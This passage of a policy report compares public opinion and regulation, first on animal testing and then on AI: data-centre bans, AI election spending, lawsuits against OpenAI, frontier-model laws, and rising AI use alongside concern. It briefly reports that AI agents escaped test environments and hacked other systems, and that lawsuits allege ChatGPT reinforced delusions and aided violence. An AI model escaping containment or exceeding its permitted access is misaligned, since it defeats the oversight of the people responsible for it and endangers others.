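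The Animal Welfare Act does not cover most laboratory animals. Congress extended it to other warm-blooded animals in 1970, but the Agriculture Department used its discretion to leave out rats, mice and birds. In 2000 the department agreed to reconsider as part of a legal settlement, but research organisations lobbied against it and Congress withheld the money to do so. In 2002 Congress wrote the exclusion into the act for rats, mice and birds bred for research.

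Larry Carbone, a laboratory animal vet, estimated in 2021 that American laboratories used about 111 million rats and mice a year, more than 99% of the mammals they used. Other researchers think the number is far lower, but even a tenth of it would be many times the number of animals the act covers. Institutions with federal health funding must follow a separate policy that protects all vertebrates, so the mice that neither the act nor the policy covers are mainly in privately funded laboratories. People told pollsters that they objected least to the use of rats and mice, so politicians took little risk by excluding them from the act.

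### Why cosmetics tests ended in Europe

The EU did end one kind of animal testing, for cosmetics, although it took 20 years. In 1993 it decided to ban sales of cosmetics with ingredients tested on animals from 1998, then postponed the ban twice because scientists had not developed enough alternative tests. A stronger law in 2003 banned animal tests on finished cosmetics from September 2004 and on ingredients from March 2009. The last ban, in March 2013, covered sales of new cosmetics that companies had tested on animals anywhere in the world to meet the requirements of the cosmetics law.

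In 2013 the European Commission let the ban take effect, although it acknowledged that some tests, such as those for effects on reproduction, still had no full replacement. Companies could keep using thousands of ingredients that already had safety data. They also had time to prepare, and firms such as L'Oréal invested in laboratory-grown human skin for testing irritation. Alternatives made the ban easier, but the approaching deadline also gave companies a reason to develop them.

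A similar ban on medical tests would harm people more, because patients may die without a new treatment, whereas shoppers can keep using existing shampoos. In the 1999 survey, 12% of respondents approved of cosmetics tests and 65% approved of leukaemia research that caused the mice the same suffering, so lawmakers who treated the two differently were following public opinion closely.

Despite this ban, EU chemicals law can still require animal tests to protect workers who handle an ingredient, and in November 2023 an EU court upheld this requirement for two sunscreen ingredients used only in cosmetics. Many people are also unsure of the rules. In 2016, 35% of Britons believed that cosmetics testing on animals was allowed in the UK, 18 years after the government stopped licensing it.

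### Votes and petitions on medical research

Swiss citizens can force a national vote on a constitutional change, and they have voted on animal experiments four times.

| Year | Proposal | In favour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Abolish vivisection | 29.5 |
| 1992 | Restrict experiments drastically and step by step | 43.6 |
| 1993 | Abolish animal experiments | 27.8 |
| 2022 | Ban experiments on animals and people | 20.9 |

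Voters rejected the 2022 proposal by nearly four to one, and no canton supported it. The proposal would also have banned medical trials on people and the import of new products developed with animal or human experiments, so opponents could warn that Swiss patients would lose access to new medicines. No party in parliament supported it. The result is strong evidence that voters opposed an immediate and total ban, but much weaker evidence of their views on gradual replacement. The step-by-step proposal of 1992 did far better than the others, although 30 years of changing opinion make a comparison with 2022 uncertain.

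Over a third of Britons counted as objectors in 2012. If Swiss opinion is at all similar, the Swiss vote implies that many people who dislike experiments will not vote to give up what comes from them. However, turnout was about 44%, so the vote did not include people who objected but stayed at home.

EU citizens have a weaker instrument, the European Citizens' Initiative. If an initiative collects a million signatures, the European Commission has to answer it but need not propose a law. In 2015 the Commission received about 1.17 million signatures for "Stop Vivisection", an initiative to end animal experiments. It refused, arguing that a ban would be premature and that EU law already aimed to replace animal experiments fully in the long run. In January 2023 it received about 1.2 million signatures for a second initiative, on cosmetics and chemicals, which also called for a plan to end all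 animal experiments. That July the Commission declined to propose new legislation but promised a roadmap for phasing out animal tests in chemical safety assessments.

A million signatures come from less than 0.3% of the EU's population, so they are stronger evidence of organisation than of majority opinion. The European Parliament is a better guide to political support. In September 2021 it voted 667 to 4 for a plan to speed up the replacement of animals in experiments, although members could vote for the plan without naming an experiment that had to stop.

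### Intimidation

Some activists tried to end experiments by frightening the people who made them possible. In 1997 a television documentary showed staff at Huntingdon Life Sciences, a British testing company, punching beagle puppies. Two years later activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC), which tried to cut the company off from its investors, banks, insurers and customers. Supporters held legal protests but also sent threats and hoax bombs, and in 2001 masked attackers beat the managing director with pickaxe handles.

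SHAC's pressure on Huntingdon's banks and insurers nearly worked, because each had little to gain from one small client. When no commercial bank would serve Huntingdon, the government arranged an account at the Bank of England and later provided insurance. In 2005, Parliament made it a crime to threaten or harm a company's business partners in order to damage animal research. Courts sent leading SHAC members to prison from 2009, and the group closed in 2014, while Huntingdon was still in business.

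Intimidation worked better against targets that the state did not rescue. The University of Cambridge gave up plans for a primate laboratory in 2004, partly because of the cost of security. A Staffordshire family stopped breeding guinea pigs after activists stole a relative's body from a churchyard. At Oxford, the builders of a new laboratory withdrew in 2004, but the university found other builders and finished it. Understanding Animal Research's *The year of anniversaries* describes a 2006 counter-protest in which the laboratory's supporters outshone its opponents.

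Understanding Animal Research's *New research shows public opinion supportive of animal research* reports that only 1% of people thought it acceptable for activists to damage property, send hate mail or use violence. Support for a total ban on animal research fell from 26% in 1999 to 17% in 2010, while trust in scientists not to cause unnecessary suffering rose from 29% to 54%. Revulsion at activists' attacks may have contributed to these changes, but no survey separated its effect from that of other causes.

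### The turn to openness

Researchers had said little in public out of fear. Times Higher Education's *Animal research* (2014) reports that research organisations decided their silence was a mistake when approval fell by 10 points between 2010 and 2012. In October 2012, more than 40 of them promised greater transparency, according to The Biologist's *British public accept the use of animals in medical research* (2014). In May 2014, an initial 72 organisations signed the Concordat on Openness on Animal Research. They agreed to explain when, how and why they used animals, to speak to the media and the public, and to report on their progress each year.

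There was some reason to doubt that secrecy caused the fall. In the 2012 survey, people were also less confident, by 12 or 13 points, that Britain had tough rules, that officials enforced them well and that inspectors would expose misconduct. Much of the change came from people who had only "tended to agree", and Ipsos MORI saw more uncertainty as well as some hardening of attitudes. People may simply have heard less about the subject after the attacks stopped.

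The agreement changed what institutions publish. The University of Manchester's *Ten organisations carried out half of all animal research in Great Britain* (2026) reports that 69 institutions and funders shared their figures for 2025. The university put itself on the list of the ten largest users, although twenty years earlier such a list could have helped attackers choose targets.

Its effect on public opinion is hard to find. In 2014, 44% of Britons described animal research organisations as "secretive" and 8% as "open", according to Times Higher Education. Two years later 42% chose "secretive", and Ipsos' *Public attitudes to animal research in 2018* found that secrecy was still the main characteristic people associated with these organisations. MRCVSonline's *Survey reveals rising public concern about animal research* reports that the share of people who opposed any use of animals on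 welfare grounds rose from 31% in 2014 to 38% in 2018.

Openness may not have caused that rise. In 2016, 76% of respondents could not recall any news story about animal research from the past year, so most people had probably not seen the new information. The survey ended four years after the agreement began, too early to record any slower effect. The evidence does rule out a quick gain in public approval, which some signatories had hoped for. Openness may still be worthwhile because it lets outsiders check what a laboratory does.

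### The plans to replace animal tests

American law required animal tests for new drugs from 1938 until December 2022, when Congress changed it so that companies could submit other evidence instead, such as tests on human cells, organs-on-chips (small devices lined with living human cells) and computer models. In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to make animal studies the exception within three to five years, starting with monoclonal antibodies, which are proteins made to attach to a chosen target in the body. NIH opened an office for non-animal methods the same month, and that December the FDA proposed reducing or dropping long safety studies in monkeys for some antibodies.

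Britain's governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to "work towards the phasing out of animal testing". In November 2025 the government published a strategy with about £75 million in funding. It wants to end required animal tests for skin irritation, eye irritation and skin allergy by the end of 2026. It also plans to stop testing the strength of botox on mice in 2027 and, by 2030, to have companies use fewer dogs and primates in studies of how drugs move through the body.

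Both governments started with tests for which scientists already had a replacement or doubted the animal results. Laboratory-grown skin and a cell test for botox had been available for years. Scientists doubted animal tests of antibodies because antibodies often attach to human proteins that differ in animals. In 2006 an antibody called TGN1412 left six volunteers in London critically ill at a dose 500 times smaller than one monkeys had tolerated. The FDA also points out that over 90% of drugs that seem safe and effective in animals never win approval. This figure is weaker evidence against animal testing than it seems, because animal tests also screen out dangerous drugs before anyone takes them, and a replacement would need to do that too.

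Better science does not fully explain the shift away from animal tests, though, because laboratories kept using them after replacements worked. To check injected drugs for fever-causing contamination, technicians used to inject rabbits and take their temperature. European drug standards recognised a test on human blood cells in 2010 but kept the rabbit test until 2026. Regulators trust methods they know, and a company that submits an unfamiliar one risks a delay. Political pressure can overcome that caution, as the cosmetics deadlines did.

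Public opinion probably explains why politicians made promises and why the British plan includes dogs and primates, even though they account for only about 5,000 procedures a year. It explains the timing less well, because American approval of animal experiments had been falling for two decades before Congress acted. Alternatives such as organs-on-chips and good human cell models mostly date from after 2010. Cost also matters, because monkeys are expensive and long studies delay a drug's sale.

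The plans differ most from public opinion on basic research, in which scientists study how bodies work without aiming at a particular treatment. Basic research made up 54% of Britain's experimental procedures in 2025, and people approve of it less than they approve of research on a disease. Regulators do not require these experiments, so they cannot end them by accepting a different test. Scientists use animals because they want to study a whole brain or immune system, which no chip can yet reproduce. The targets in the British strategy that have deadlines mostly do not cover this work.

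## Protest, lawsuits and new law aimed at AI companies

Opponents of AI have had their clearest victories where winning means giving up little. Hundreds of American towns and counties have banned or paused the building of data centres, the warehouses of computers in which developers train and run their models. There are fewer laws on the models themselves, and most of them only require companies to disclose information. Campaigners against animal experiments had similar results. They won a ban on cosmetics tests, where shoppers had little to lose, but could not stop animal experiments in medical research.

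### Opposition to data centres

Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys found that 49% of American adults opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them in February and March 2026 (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026). By June and July, 61% were opposed and 14% in support (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026). The change is unlikely to be due to chance, because opposition rose by 12.5 points, give or take about 3.5, among the 1,241 people interviewed both times (full results in the Center's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

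A growing dislike of AI can't explain the rise, because opinion of AI in general hardly changed over the same months. The share of people expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, which is within sampling error. Heavy AI users were much less likely than non-users to expect a negative effect (29% compared with 54%), but almost as likely to oppose a data centre nearby (60% compared with 64%).

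Electricity bills are a better candidate. In a Quinnipiac poll, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community, mainly citing electricity costs, water use and noise, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). In a Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% supported a local data centre and 28% opposed it. Support fell to 23% if the data centre added $5 a month to respondents' energy bills, and to 12% if it added $50. The initial result was far more favourable than Annenberg's, perhaps because some respondents had not thought about their bills until the pollster mentioned them.

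Concern about one's own neighbourhood explains only part of the opposition to data centres. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reports that in the October Ipsos survey, in which 57% called AI bad for society, about two-thirds opposed new data centres anywhere in the United States. Even more opposed one in their own community.

### What the local bans have stopped

By October 2026, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or ban on data centres (ABC 10 News San Diego, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*, 2026). States have been slower. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced a moratorium on the largest new data centres, and Texas also paused permits for large ones. *Hochul's Data Center Moratorium Lands as $130 Billion in Projects Stalled Nationwide* (Zafar, 2026) counted 14 states where similar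 bans had been proposed, including Maine, where one failed by a single vote. In August, *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that governors and legislators elsewhere were hesitant to follow New York.

The number of bans is a poor measure of their effect. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, notes that governments increasingly adopt restrictions before anyone has proposed a project. Such a restriction blocks no pending project, so the government gives up no jobs or tax revenue it was expecting.

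The research firm SemiAnalysis checked the projects individually, and Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* summarises the results from October. Companies were planning about 21 gigawatts of data centres in places with moratoria, and the firm expected delays to only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts. That is 11% of the capacity planned in those places, and equal to about 6% of the 38 gigawatts the firm expected to open nationwide in 2027. The other projects were on sites the moratorium didn't cover, already had permits, or would not start building until the pause ended. SemiAnalysis left out the Texas pause and could not count projects that companies never proposed because they expected opposition, so the true effect is probably larger.

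Headlines have suggested that opposition has had a much bigger effect on data centers. The $130 billion in Zafar's title refers to projects that stalled in a single quarter, but a stalled project may still go ahead. In February, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that the research firm Sightline had counted only nine cancellations, although more than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 were late. Opponents did not cause all the delays. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traces a widely repeated claim about lost capacity to a news story about America's dependence on Chinese electrical parts.

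Local bans on data centres count as regulation, but they affect the three disputed practices only indirectly. A shortage of data centres would slow AI development, but a developer that one county rejects can build in another. Zoning rules also don't limit what a developer does with people's data or how much its agents may do on their own.

### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November 2026, voters decided 41 local ballot measures affecting data centres and sided against data centres in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that 21 of the measures were in Ohio. Four Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and at least five banned all data centres. A measure in Wisconsin requires voters' approval for any development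 costing more than $450 million. Some of the measures in Illinois and New Jersey were only advisory.

Such votes take place where opponents have organised, so 40 out of 41 doesn't mean that nearly every American town would vote the same way. In Ohio, however, the votes can be compared with a statewide poll. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) lists five communities where bans or limits passed with about 70% of the vote or more. In a Bowling Green State University poll the month before, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction. Ruddock also describes Conserve Ohio, a volunteer movement that helped ten cities and villages change their charters and won in all ten. Without such a group, there might have been no vote, even with the same majority in favour.

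Data centres also came up in races for office. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine had called for a pause in construction, and Democrats won control of Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity companies, for the first time since 1996. Ruddock cautions that one issue rarely decides a statewide race. Exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) support this. Data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, but not the most important issue. Most voters who opposed a local data centre backed Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed one and still voted mainly for Republican candidates. A ballot measure let those Republicans reject a data centre without voting against their party, which may be why the measures did so well.

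### Campaign money from the AI industry

Super PACs spent $79 million of AI money on races for 68 congressional seats. These committees may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

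Leading the Future and Public First fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's law on frontier AI and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts their combined spending on Bores slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries. Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

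The industry was more cautious in the general election. Sledge calculated that by late October, only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Among competitive races, Leading the Future spent the most supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline" during the campaign.

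In the 2026 midterms, the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups lost nine of the first twelve competitive races that news organisations called, after spending $74.7 million on the losers (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). More than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money in Ohio's Senate race. Democrats also won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and most Republicans supported by either AI network lost. A bad year for Republicans explains these results at least as well as voters' views on AI regulation do.

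The industry's behaviour is better evidence of its reputation. Its super PACs mostly stayed out of close races, where voters might have held the industry's support against a candidate, and in October OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In the new Congress, Democrats will chair the committees that can summon company executives. Senator Ed Markey said technology companies would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Hearings can embarrass companies but cannot impose legal obligations on them.

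### Boycotts and protests at the companies

Protests against AI developers have been much smaller than those against data centres. In September 2025 a few people went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco and Google DeepMind's in London. They asked the companies to stop racing to build more powerful AI, but neither did.

The best-known boycott, QuitGPT, began in early 2026. It first urged people to cancel ChatGPT because Brockman had donated to a super PAC that supports Trump. It grew at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon on terms Anthropic had refused. The analytics firm Sensor Tower found that the number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app almost quadrupled in a day. Organisers claimed more than a million participants, but that count included people who had only signed up or shared a message.

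The ease of switching chatbots limits what a boycott can achieve. Many users who left OpenAI presumably moved to Claude or Gemini, whose makers also train on users' chats and release new models quickly. The boycott could punish OpenAI for its politics and military work, but it gave the industry no reason to change practices that all the large developers share.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

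On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to win users' trust and then letting it reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and help people plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a report from the newsletter Platformer. OpenAI, which had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, answered that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants policies that apply to the whole industry.

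The suits rely on consumer protection law, as AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) explains, so the states did not have to wait for a law on AI. They also had experience from cases against social media companies. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that Meta had already agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. Florida had sued OpenAI in June and British Columbia in September, and there are dozens of private suits.

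Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, although Republicans are less likely than Democrats to say the government has done too little to regulate AI. Child safety evidently appeals to officials who might otherwise oppose regulation. The complaints are mostly about harm to users and false assurances of safety. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) indicates that the states also object to what OpenAI's agents can do, so the dispute is partly about autonomy. None of the allegations in these reports concerns training on users' chats or the speed of releases.

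The public worries about AI's effect on children, but it worries more about privacy. In the Annenberg survey, 61% expected AI to have a negative effect on children's safety online and 11% a positive one, a difference of 50 points. The difference was 63 points for personal privacy and data security, the largest of the 13 subjects in the survey. A lawyer can more easily build a case around a teenager's death than around a small loss of privacy that millions of people share, which probably explains the focus on children better than the polls do.

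### American laws on frontier models

California was the first state to regulate frontier developers specifically. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most capable models must publish information about each new model when they release it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report such dangers.

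New York's RAISE Act, which Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect in January 2027.

Both laws replaced stronger proposals. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and made it easier to hold them liable for catastrophes. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban, the provision most likely to slow a release, and brought the law closer to California's.

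Other state laws deal with data and children. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work. The law doesn't let people refuse to have their data used. Another California law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine.

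Technology companies and their allies have tried to get federal law to override state AI rules (*pre-emption*). In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state regulation of AI for ten years. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told his advisers to draft a law overriding them. The draft was to exempt state laws on child safety and most rules on data centres, the two subjects on which states have been most active. In November 2026 Leading the Future was still campaigning for national AI rules.

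In Annenberg's spring survey, 52% of Americans wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% preferred the states and 33% were unsure. In the same survey, 65% said that the government had done too little. Supporters of pre-emption could cite the 52%, but people who want Washington to lead may not want it to cancel state laws without replacing them, and the survey had no question about that.

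### President Trump's changing position

Trump's public statements about AI changed several times in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September, two days after the leaders of the main AI companies endorsed a slower pace, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the *Washington Examiner*. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", but he also said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management.

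Trump softened his tone close to an election in which AI was unpopular. Labow reported that in late September only 31% of adults approved of his handling of AI, which gave him a reason to sound more careful. But he put an intelligence chief in charge of the task force, which suggests another motive, because a president mainly answering voters' worries about jobs, bills and children would be unlikely to make that choice. None of the four statements created a rule for developers on data, autonomy or speed.

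### Europe and Britain

The European Union has the strongest powers over frontier developers. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web.

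The Act sets no waiting period between models, but the power to keep a model off the market could delay a release in Europe. The first major case under the Act may concern autonomy. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think an exemption for research puts such tests outside the law. If they are right, the Commission could regulate the models a company sells but not tests in which the company loses control of a model.

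Another part of the Act requires human oversight of AI in uses where mistakes could do serious harm, including hiring and lending. This requirement would partly match what Americans told Rutgers they wanted. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, partly because technical standards were not ready.

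Britain has no general law on AI. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models, and a parliamentary committee called for a bill in September 2026. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that humans must always keep control of AI and warned that it might soon improve itself without human direction. His office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. According to the magazine *Business Quarter*, Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British bill.

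The table shows how little of this activity concerns the three practices in which opinion and behaviour differ most clearly.

| Action | Status in December 2026 | Data use | Autonomy | Speed | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local data centre bans | In force in hundreds of places | No | No | Indirectly | Land, power and water |
| States' suits against OpenAI | Pending | No | Slightly | No | Child safety and deception |
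| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | In force; from January 2027 | No | Slightly | No | Disclosure of risks and incidents |
| California's training data law | In force | Disclosure only | No | No | Disclosure |
| California's SB 243 | In force | No | No | No | Child safety and disclosure |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Disclosure and copyright | Yes, for serious risks | Possible sales limits | Risk management |
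| Britain's proposed compact | Not agreed | No | Yes | No | Human control |

### Demand for rules and distrust of those who make them

Most Americans want AI regulated more strictly. In the Rutgers survey, 59% said that AI should be strictly regulated because of its risks, and 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. Democrats (62%) and Republicans (57%) gave similar answers. The question gave an argument for each option, which makes it fairer than most, but the sample was not random. Annenberg surveyed a random panel in the summer and found a wider gap, with 68% saying the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% saying it had done too much. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* found 60% in favour of more regulation.

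In February, Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of respondents had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. A smaller share, 59%, lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In AP-NORC's September poll, 39% trusted neither party on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more.

Partisanship accounts for part of the distrust. Between 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and 2026, when Republicans held the presidency and Congress, the share with little or no confidence in the government rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. Most Republicans still had little confidence even with their party in power.

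If voters don't trust either party to regulate AI well, a senator who spends a year on a bill may gain few votes from it. Voters can judge a local ban more easily, because they can see whether a data centre goes up but can't easily tell whether a company has managed its catastrophic risks properly.

### Opinion, incidents and lobbying

The case that regulation follows public opinion is strongest for data centres, where many of the new rules came from a direct vote. Public opinion also seems to have limited what the industry could win elsewhere. Senators of both parties refused to block state AI laws, and Trump's later order exempted the two kinds of rule that would have been hardest to attack in public. Republican officials have sued a leading AI company even though Trump opposes strong regulation.

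Public opinion and local disputes probably influenced each other, though. Many local moratoria came before Annenberg's summer survey, and news about them may have led people to worry about their electricity bills. Nobody has yet compared opinion in individual counties before and after a dispute, which would help separate cause from effect.

Public opinion explains the laws on models less well. Lawmakers have mostly passed rules on disclosure and child safety. If they were simply following the polls, they would have started with privacy, where expectations are worst, or with the pace of development, to which well over half of Americans object. Opinion also cannot by itself explain why a law passed or a lawsuit began when it did, because concern about AI has been nearly flat since 2023.

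Incidents explain the timing better. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before killing himself, sued OpenAI. The company introduced parental controls the next month, and Newsom signed SB 243 in October. The bill was already before the legislature when the parents sued, so the proposal preceded the shock, as it did with thalidomide. In Europe, the planned investigations follow the escapes of AI agents, but they rely on powers from a law that the Commission first proposed in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

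Lobbying helps explain what the laws contain. Industry groups and several developers fought SB 1047, and companies pressed for a weaker RAISE Act. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which mainly required large developers to publish the kind of safety plan several already had. Public pressure may have made it harder for politicians to do nothing, but the public had no detailed proposal of its own, and companies were involved when politicians decided how much to do.

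## Rising use of AI alongside rising concern

Most people who object to what AI developers do have neither protested nor sued, and many of them use the products. About half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and Gottfried and colleagues found that 24% do so every day. The 2024 question counted anyone who had ever tried one, so regular use has probably grown faster than these figures show. Rutgers counted everyone who had used at least one major AI tool and got a higher figure, 72%, up from 50% in November 2024. General concern about AI hardly changed over those two years, but the share of Rutgers respondents who were angry about it rose from 19% to 30%.

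Drawing on a survey of more than 18,000 people in 23 markets, the consulting firm EY argues in *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026) that people say they distrust AI but "their everyday choices show they are using it regardless". A developer could conclude that people accept its practices, whatever they tell pollsters, but 75% of respondents in the same survey wanted stronger rules for how organisations use AI.

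### Four explanations

At least four reasons could explain why people use a product while objecting to its maker's practices. Each leads to a different prediction about what they would do if refusing became easy.

| Explanation | If people could refuse a practice with one click | Support for stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Their choices show what they really want | Few would refuse | Weak, especially among heavy users |
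| They like the product but want different rules | Many would refuse the practice and keep the product | Strong, even among heavy users |
| They are resigned | Many would refuse once they believed it worked | Strong, though few act on it |
| They have no practical way to refuse | Many would refuse at once | Strong, especially where use is compulsory |

Resignation differs from having no way to refuse because a resigned person may be wrong to think they have no choice. Someone who never looks for ChatGPT's training setting because "they take everything anyway" is resigned, since the setting lets users keep their chats out of training. An employee whose manager insists on an AI tool has no similar way to opt out.

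Much of the AI use at work is required. In the Rutgers survey, 44% of employed adults used AI for work and 31% said their job required it. If everyone whose job requires AI does use it, about seven in ten people who use AI for work are required to. But job requirements can't explain personal use, which rose from 45% of all adults in late 2024 to 68%. Some personal use is not a deliberate choice. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, and another 10% did not know whether they did.

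Three in ten adults told Pew that chatbots improved their productivity, and only 5% said they harmed it. But liking the product doesn't seem to make people content with the rules. About half of daily users in the Rutgers survey were worried about AI, and Anthropic's heavy users wanted government involvement as much as other people did. This fits the second explanation better than the first.

### The privacy paradox and its critics

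Long before ChatGPT, researchers were arguing about a similar puzzle called the *privacy paradox*, in which people say in surveys that they care about privacy but then hand over personal data for a small discount or a free app. Marketers often treat the behaviour as people's true preference and dismiss the survey answers as talk.

Some critics reply that people don't know what they are agreeing to. Lorrie Faith Cranor and Aleecia McDonald estimated in 2012 that an internet user would need 25 days a year to read every privacy policy they encounter. Others reply that people know enough to think resistance is pointless. In *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, Turow, Hennessy and Draper tested the second claim with a 2015 telephone survey of 1,506 randomly selected American internet users.

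The interviewers asked respondents to imagine that their usual supermarket offered them discounts in exchange for information about all their grocery purchases. Among other statements, they read out "I want to have control over what marketers can learn about me online" and one about having come to accept that one has little such control. The researchers classed anyone who agreed with both as resigned. Turow, Lelkes and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2022 with a probability sample of 2,014 adults, most of whom answered online, for *Americans Cannot Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (2023). The last two rows of the table are approximate figures derived from the published percentages.

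| Result | 2015 (%) | 2022 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Resigned, among all respondents | 58 | 74 |
| Accepted the supermarket's offer | 43 | 47 |
| Resigned, among those who accepted | 57 | 81 |
| Believed in such trade-offs, among those who accepted | 32 | 50 |
| Accepted, among resigned people | 42 | 51 |
| Accepted, among everyone else | 44 | 34 |

Both reports conclude that people who give up their data are more likely to be resigned than to think the exchange fair. The percentages support this, but they don't show that resignation made anyone accept. In 2015, resigned people were no more likely than others to take the discount, and that year's report found no correlation (−0.01). Belief in trade-offs predicted acceptance much better, with a correlation of 0.56. The 2022 results give more support to the idea that resignation leads people to accept, because resigned people were about 17 points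 more likely to do so.

The rise in resignation from 58% to 74% is also uncertain because the survey wording changed. In 2015 people agreed that they had "come to accept" their lack of control, and in 2022 that they had "come to believe" they lacked control, which is easier to agree with. Agreeing with both statements may only reflect a realistic view of online advertising. At least 31% of those who accepted the offer in 2022 were both resigned and in favour of trade-offs, so the two groups overlap considerably.

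The surveys show that accepting a deal is weak evidence of approving of it. About half of those who accepted in 2022 did not believe in such trade-offs. In the 2015 survey, interviewers then told respondents what the supermarket might infer from their shopping. Acceptance fell from 43% to 33% if it would infer whether they bought low-fat food, to 21% for their family's health, and to 19% for their racial or ethnic background. Facebook funded the 2022 survey with an unrestricted grant, though the findings are unfavorable to its business.

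Draper and Turow, in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, argue that resignation is a rational response to surveillance and that routine corporate practices encourage it. In an interview on a University of Sydney website, Draper added that feeling powerless can discourage people from acting, alone or together. If so, resignation would protect a company from backlash without winning it approval. But resignation doesn't stop people from wanting a law. In the 2022 survey, 79% said it was urgent for Congress to regulate how companies use personal information.

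### What people do when refusing is easy

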